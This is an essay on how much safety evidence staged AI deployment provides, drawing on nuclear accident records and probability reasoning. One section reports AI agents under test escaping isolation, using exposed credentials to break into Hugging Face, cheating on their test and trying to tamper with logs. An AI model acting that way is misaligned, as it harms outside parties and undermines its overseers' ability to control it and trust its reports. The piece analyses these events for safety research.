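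OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI gradually is safer than developing it in secret and releasing it all at once. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued for deploying less powerful versions first, so that developers would face fewer situations where they have only one chance to get things right. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, to arrive at a single moment, which is why it held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

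On this view, staged deployment has three benefits that matter more than the count of uneventful tasks. A model that is becoming dangerous should first fail in smaller ways, while people can still correct it. Banks, software companies and governments get time to strengthen their defences. Developers also learn why models misbehave, and this knowledge can carry over to a new model even when the old model's record doesn't. For example, OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy suggests that any model trained on users' ratings could develop the same problem.

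Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can observe failures and try again only until an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. After that, their methods have to work the first time, on a more capable system with options that no earlier system had. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch. Gradual deployment gives engineers more practice before that point but doesn't remove the difference in conditions after it.

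The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what developers learn still applies after the change. Developers can collect some evidence on this by leaving a safeguard unchanged, testing it on each new model and recording how quickly it weakens. A safeguard that held across several large increases in capability would support OpenAI's view, while one that needed rebuilding each time would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But even a safeguard that held would have been tested only on models that could not yet prevail.

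### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around this, shared information through an internal software service, and used exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

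The incident supports the case for gradual learning. It was serious but far from catastrophic, and it exposed a weakness that OpenAI could address. OpenAI promised stricter isolation, tighter network limits and more monitoring. TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down autonomous systems. The agents also acted before they were powerful enough to prevail.

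Other facts support the pessimists, since a warning helps only if somebody recognises it in time. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Earlier, the agents had used the internal service so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI's security staff locked it down without realising how much was happening. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signs could have led to a faster response.

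*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents also found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Their results were therefore not 1,200 independent trials. If the tampering succeeded, an upper bound based on such logs would be invalid.

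The attack happened during internal testing, so a gate based only on customer use would have missed it. A developer needs to include its own training and testing in the record, especially where it has reduced the safeguards.

How much anyone learns also depends on the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the agents' behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

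OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot for us and the world". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but said it might be the last. The attack shows that a warning can come before a catastrophe, which is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but we can't infer from it that the next failure will also be small enough to study.

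### Predicted accidents and reactor-years

Nuclear power seems to be a case where experience can be used to check a predicted rate of very serious accidents. Engineers' models typically put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The world's nuclear power plants have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, not counting smaller accidents in which some fuel melted.

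| Predicted core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is compatible with the higher prediction but hardly with the lower one, at least as an average for all reactors. The best modern plants may still be as safe as the lower prediction implies. Counting Fukushima as one accident also affects the comparison, because a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors.

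This check works because core damage can happen more than once. The industry survived each accident, investigated it and kept counting accidents. Hundreds of reactors run for decades with few changes to their basic design, while AI developers may replace a model within weeks. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being observed, which a reactor does not.

Core damage can also occur without the worse outcome, a large release of radioactive material. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the material inside. Reactor-years therefore test predictions about an intermediate event, and AI developers have no agreed equivalent to count. When nuclear engineers need much stronger claims, they too would need an impractical amount of experience to confirm them. Littlewood and Strigini report in a later article that the automatic protection system for a proposed British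 reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant, Sizewell B. Confirming that by counting would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

### What has to carry the claim

The claim that a catastrophe is unlikely has to rest mainly on reasons why the system couldn't cause one. The most direct reason is that it lacks a necessary ability. To show this, testers break the catastrophe into steps, such as escaping from a sandbox, obtaining computing power and avoiding detection, and try hard to make the model complete them. The evidence is strongest when the model fails at much easier versions of these steps even after training on them. The easier versions leave a safety margin, and the training makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. The claim no longer holds once a new model, or a new tool for the old one,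 supplies the missing ability.

The second reason is a limit on the system's reach. The travel company can keep a copy of its records on equipment the agent can't contact, and regularly check that it can restore them. Then even a million misguided attempts to delete everything can't destroy that copy. At OpenAI, the agents escaped through a service meant for downloading software packages. Reviewers therefore have to examine the connections a limit permits as well as those it blocks.

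Either argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's estimate would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small is a poor guide to the actual risk unless the argument behind it is almost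 as certain.

The true risk can also be lower than estimated, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed may be too optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They recommend examining the theory, the model and the calculations separately, since an argument can fail at any of them.

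Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini reach a similar result for engineering in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. If assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and sure that it fails at most once in a thousand, the worst-case risk on its first use is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Uneventful use gradually lowers this figure for failures that could occur on any use, but not for a catastrophe that could not have happened during the early stages.

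A second argument lowers the estimated risk if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a model lacks the ability to escape, and 95% confident that the limits on its reach would hold if it had that ability. The reviewers put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten if both arguments fail.

| How the arguments fail | Chance that both are wrong | Chance of catastrophe |
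|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The second is wrong in half the cases where the first is | 1 in 40 | 1 in 400 |

The second row could apply if both arguments relied on the same logs, or if the testers who underestimated the model's hacking skills also designed its isolation.

All these inputs are judgements, and a critic could object that nobody has measured them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers usually have to work with rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing also carries risks. It points out that the engineers who warned about Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

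Field experience can improve one of these judgements, the estimate of how likely a safety argument is to be wrong. Bishop and colleagues propose studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. A developer could keep such a record of its own claims that a model lacked an ability or that a barrier would hold. If two of its last 20 claims had failed, it could hardly put the next claim's chance of failing at 1 in 1,000. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its claims fail, it would need about 300 comparable claims without a failure.
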